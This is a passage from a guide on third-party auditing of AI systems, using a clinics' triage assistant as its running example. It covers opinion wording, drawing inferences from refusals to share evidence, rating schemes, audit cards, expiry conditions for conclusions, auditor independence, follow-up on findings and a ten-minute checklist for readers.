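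The wording must be blunt. IAASA rejects "subject to" as too weak for a qualified opinion. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must write that the client engaged them to audit the accounts, not that they audited them. The auditor also may not disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole and, in the same report, give a clean opinion on one part under the same accounting rules.

An auditor who issues a disclaimer must still report known faults. If the clinics withhold the archive and the auditor has already seen the assistant miss a stroke, ISAE 3000 requires the report to describe both the withheld archive and the missed stroke.

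### When a refusal should count against the company

Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an adverse inference, holding the refusal against the company, if it denies access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705 as a precedent. Under that standard, however, auditors give an adverse opinion only when they have enough evidence of a pervasive fault. Restrictions imposed by managers may still affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk and decision whether to continue.

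A refusal to share evidence is a stronger sign of a fault when the owners of sound assistants rarely refuse. Suppose 20 of every 100 assistants have a serious fault. The owners of 12 of these refuse to show their complaints files, and so do the owners of 16 of the 80 sound assistants, who are worried about patients' privacy. Then 12 of the 28 refusals (43%) involve a faulty assistant, compared with 20% of all assistants.

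Now suppose the auditor offers to read the files on the owners' premises with the names removed, and 12 of the 16 owners of sound assistants accept but none of the others do. Then 16 refusals remain, and 12 of them (75%) involve a faulty assistant.

The auditor should therefore offer every reasonable protection before holding a refusal against anyone. Even then, a quarter of these owners have sound assistants, so the auditor should not report that the assistant fails. The auditor should report what they asked for, what protections they offered and what reason the clinics gave. The board can then treat the requirement as unproven and postpone the release without guessing what is in the file.

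### Reducing an audit to one rating

Some readers want a grade instead of a carefully worded sentence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a prototype with four components:

- a responsibility matrix, which sets out how far leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people should be involved at each stage of a system's life
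- an interview protocol with questions for each of these groups
- a maturity matrix, which grades around 40 topics as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, once for the process and once for the outcome
- a report template

The assessor turns the grades into a rating for each of five stages, from the original idea to monitoring after release:

| Rating | Meaning | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|
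| 1 | Inadequate access to perform the evaluation | The assessor cannot grade at least one topic |
| 2 | Adequate access, but the system falls below baseline expectations | At least one grade is "lagging" |
| 3 | The system meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice | The lowest grade is "basic" |
| 4 | The system meets best practice | Every grade is "intermediate" or better |

The lowest stage rating becomes the overall rating. If the clinics' assistant earned a 4 in each of four stages and a 2 in the fifth, deployment and monitoring, its overall rating would be 2. An average would give it 3.6 and hide the weakness.

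On this scale, however, a 1 takes precedence over a 2, so an owner who expects a 2 could withhold one document and get a 1 instead, which readers might take for a paperwork problem. Reporting access separately from quality would be better.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, interviewing 11 people across the two. Company leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

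Six experts also reviewed the prototype, and most found it sound. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. This is early evidence, and the pilots collected no data on outcomes, so under the prototype's own rules both systems arguably deserved a 1. Part of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance.

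### Audit cards

A grade leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary with six kinds of information. They also want auditors to explain their choices, assumptions and limitations throughout. They checked 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems, written by developers and outside evaluators between October 2023 and February 2025:

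| Information | What the card should include | What the 20 reports included |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 12 gave some details of expertise, but only 3 covered background |
| What | The scope, the purpose and what would make the results obsolete | Most described the scope, but none said what would make the results obsolete |
| How | The procedures and what the scores mean | All gave at least a general overview |
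| Access and resources | Access to the system, time, computing power and money | 7 specified these |
| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid | 3 gave details, mostly about people hired for human comparison tests |
| Review | Independent checks and a way to submit corrections | 4 mentioned peer review or a quality check, and 5 invited public feedback |

The reports averaged 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 2, though practice may have changed since early 2025. The score measures openness rather than quality, so a report could get full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The rules gave evaluators little reason to disclose more, since only 2 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined called for reporting the auditors' access and resources.

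### When the conclusion expires

An audit report describes a system as it was when it was audited. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor considers events up to the date of the report and must respond to later discoveries that might have changed the report, but has no duty to keep testing. The clinics' tests ended on 9 March, three weeks before the report date of 30 March. On 30 March, the auditor should therefore check that the system still matches the tested version and get a signed statement that nothing relevant has changed. After that, readers have to rely on the expiry conditions.

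Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse or drop to a lower level automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They would match the frequency of reviews to the speed of change. Governance might need a deep review once or twice a year, a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor configurations continuously. For the clinics, that could mean:

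| What may change | When to check | What voids the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model, filter, system prompt or alert software | Before each release | Any change that could affect which messages produce alerts |
| Settings, or an unannounced update by the supplier | Automatically every day, with a weekly rerun of the 299 archived emergencies | A mismatch with the tested settings, or a missed emergency |
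| How patients write | Twice a year, when nurses read a full week of messages | A miss rate clearly above 1%, or false alarms above 5% |
| The use, such as a new language or permission to give doses | Before the new use begins | Any use outside the scope, though only for that use |
| How nurses handle alerts and review misses | Every six months | Alerts left unanswered, or reviews that often take longer than a working day |
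| A serious incident | At once | A cause that the audit did not consider, until the auditor has investigated it |

A rough calculation can help the clinics decide how often to test. Suppose an unannounced update raises the miss rate from 1% to 5%, adding 0.6 missed emergencies a day. If the clinics tested once a quarter, as the AIUC-1 standard requires, the fault would go unnoticed for about 45 days on average and cause 27 extra misses. With weekly tests, it would go unnoticed for three or four days and cause about two. But rerunning the archived messages cannot reveal a change in how patients write.

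If every small change voided the conclusion, a company that updates its product weekly would almost never have a valid audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet agrees on how large a change should trigger a new review. The clinics can avoid much of the problem by letting only the affected conclusions lapse. For example, a new filter voids the result on emergency alerts but not the one on whether the supplier keeps patients' messages.

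The auditor could write the expiry condition like this:

> This conclusion applies to version 2.2 with the settings we recorded on 18 February. It expires on 30 September, or earlier if anyone changes the model, filter, system prompt or alert software, or if the clinics use the assistant for another purpose.

### Who pays, edits and publishes

The clinics chose the auditor and pay the fee. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees may threaten the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher limit because there are so few companies to audit. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and impose a waiting period on people who move between the auditor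 and the company.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the people who understand these systems best, since many AI experts own shares in the leading companies. The proposed compromise is to let experts with conflicts do technical work if they disclose their interests and work under an independent lead. This seems sensible as long as the lead actually makes the judgements. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings may help, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that it improved financial audits.

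When the clinics correct facts in the draft, the auditor should record each objection and the response to it. The clinics' board could also ask to see the first draft of the conclusion beside the final one. If "does not meet" has become "largely meets", the record should show what new evidence justified the change.

If the company publishes only a summary, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to attest that it is fair. Otherwise the summary could be accurate but include only the favourable findings.

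### Whether companies act on the findings

Companies can also publish a critical report and do nothing about it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports dated March 2023 to August 2026. It classed 211 as adverse findings that might indicate a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 findings met its criteria for significant risk.

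For 154 of those 179, or 86%, they found no public record that the company had responded specifically and proportionately, such as by adding a safeguard, and had linked that response to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 154 would include any company that fixed a fault quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, so this result does not show that companies ignored 86% of the warnings. But the public can't distinguish such a company from one that did nothing. Stephen Casper worked on this study, on *Audit Cards* and on several of the proposals for deeper access, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the count.

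An auditor can make inaction easier to spot by giving each serious finding an owner, a deadline and a date for a retest. For example, if the clinics' logs omit some alert times, the report could list the engineer responsible for the fix and the retest date.

### Judging a finished audit in ten minutes

Desai advises executives who are choosing AI suppliers to find out who did the assessment, whether they had the right expertise, and what they examined and excluded. A reader with ten minutes can spend about one on each of these questions:

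1. Does the auditor give an opinion, report that nothing came to their attention, or give no conclusion?
2. Which version and settings did they audit, and are those the ones I would use?
3. What was the pass mark, who chose it, and did they choose it before seeing the results?
4. Does the scope include the harm I fear most?
5. How many relevant tests did the auditor run, and who chose them? If there were no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives roughly the highest failure rate that the result leaves open.
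6. What did the auditor ask for and not get?
7. Which of the company's statements did they accept without checking?
8. Who did the work, and have they advised the company or do they own shares in it?
9. Who paid, and who could change the report or stop its publication?
10. When does the conclusion expire, and has anything changed since the tests?

If the report does not answer the second or third question, the reader can stop reading, because they cannot tell what passed or what it had to do to pass.

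Exaggeration often begins after the auditor has finished. Here are some claims that the clinics' marketing team might make, and what the audit supports:

| Claim | What the audit supports |
|---|---|
| "Independent auditors found our assistant safe." | It met a requirement about emergency alerts. The audit did not cover emotional dependence, among other harms. |
| "It catches 100% of emergencies." | It caught all 300 in the live test. It could still miss almost 1%, or about 55 a year. |
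| "Auditors confirmed that it works in Spanish." | They found no misses in about 120 Spanish emergencies, which rules out only miss rates above 2.5%. |
| "Nobody can get at another patient's records." | 100 attempts failed. Up to about 3% of similar attempts might succeed, and a skilled attacker might do better. |
| "Version 3 is built on our audited technology." | The conclusion on emergency alerts lapsed when the clinics replaced version 2.2. |
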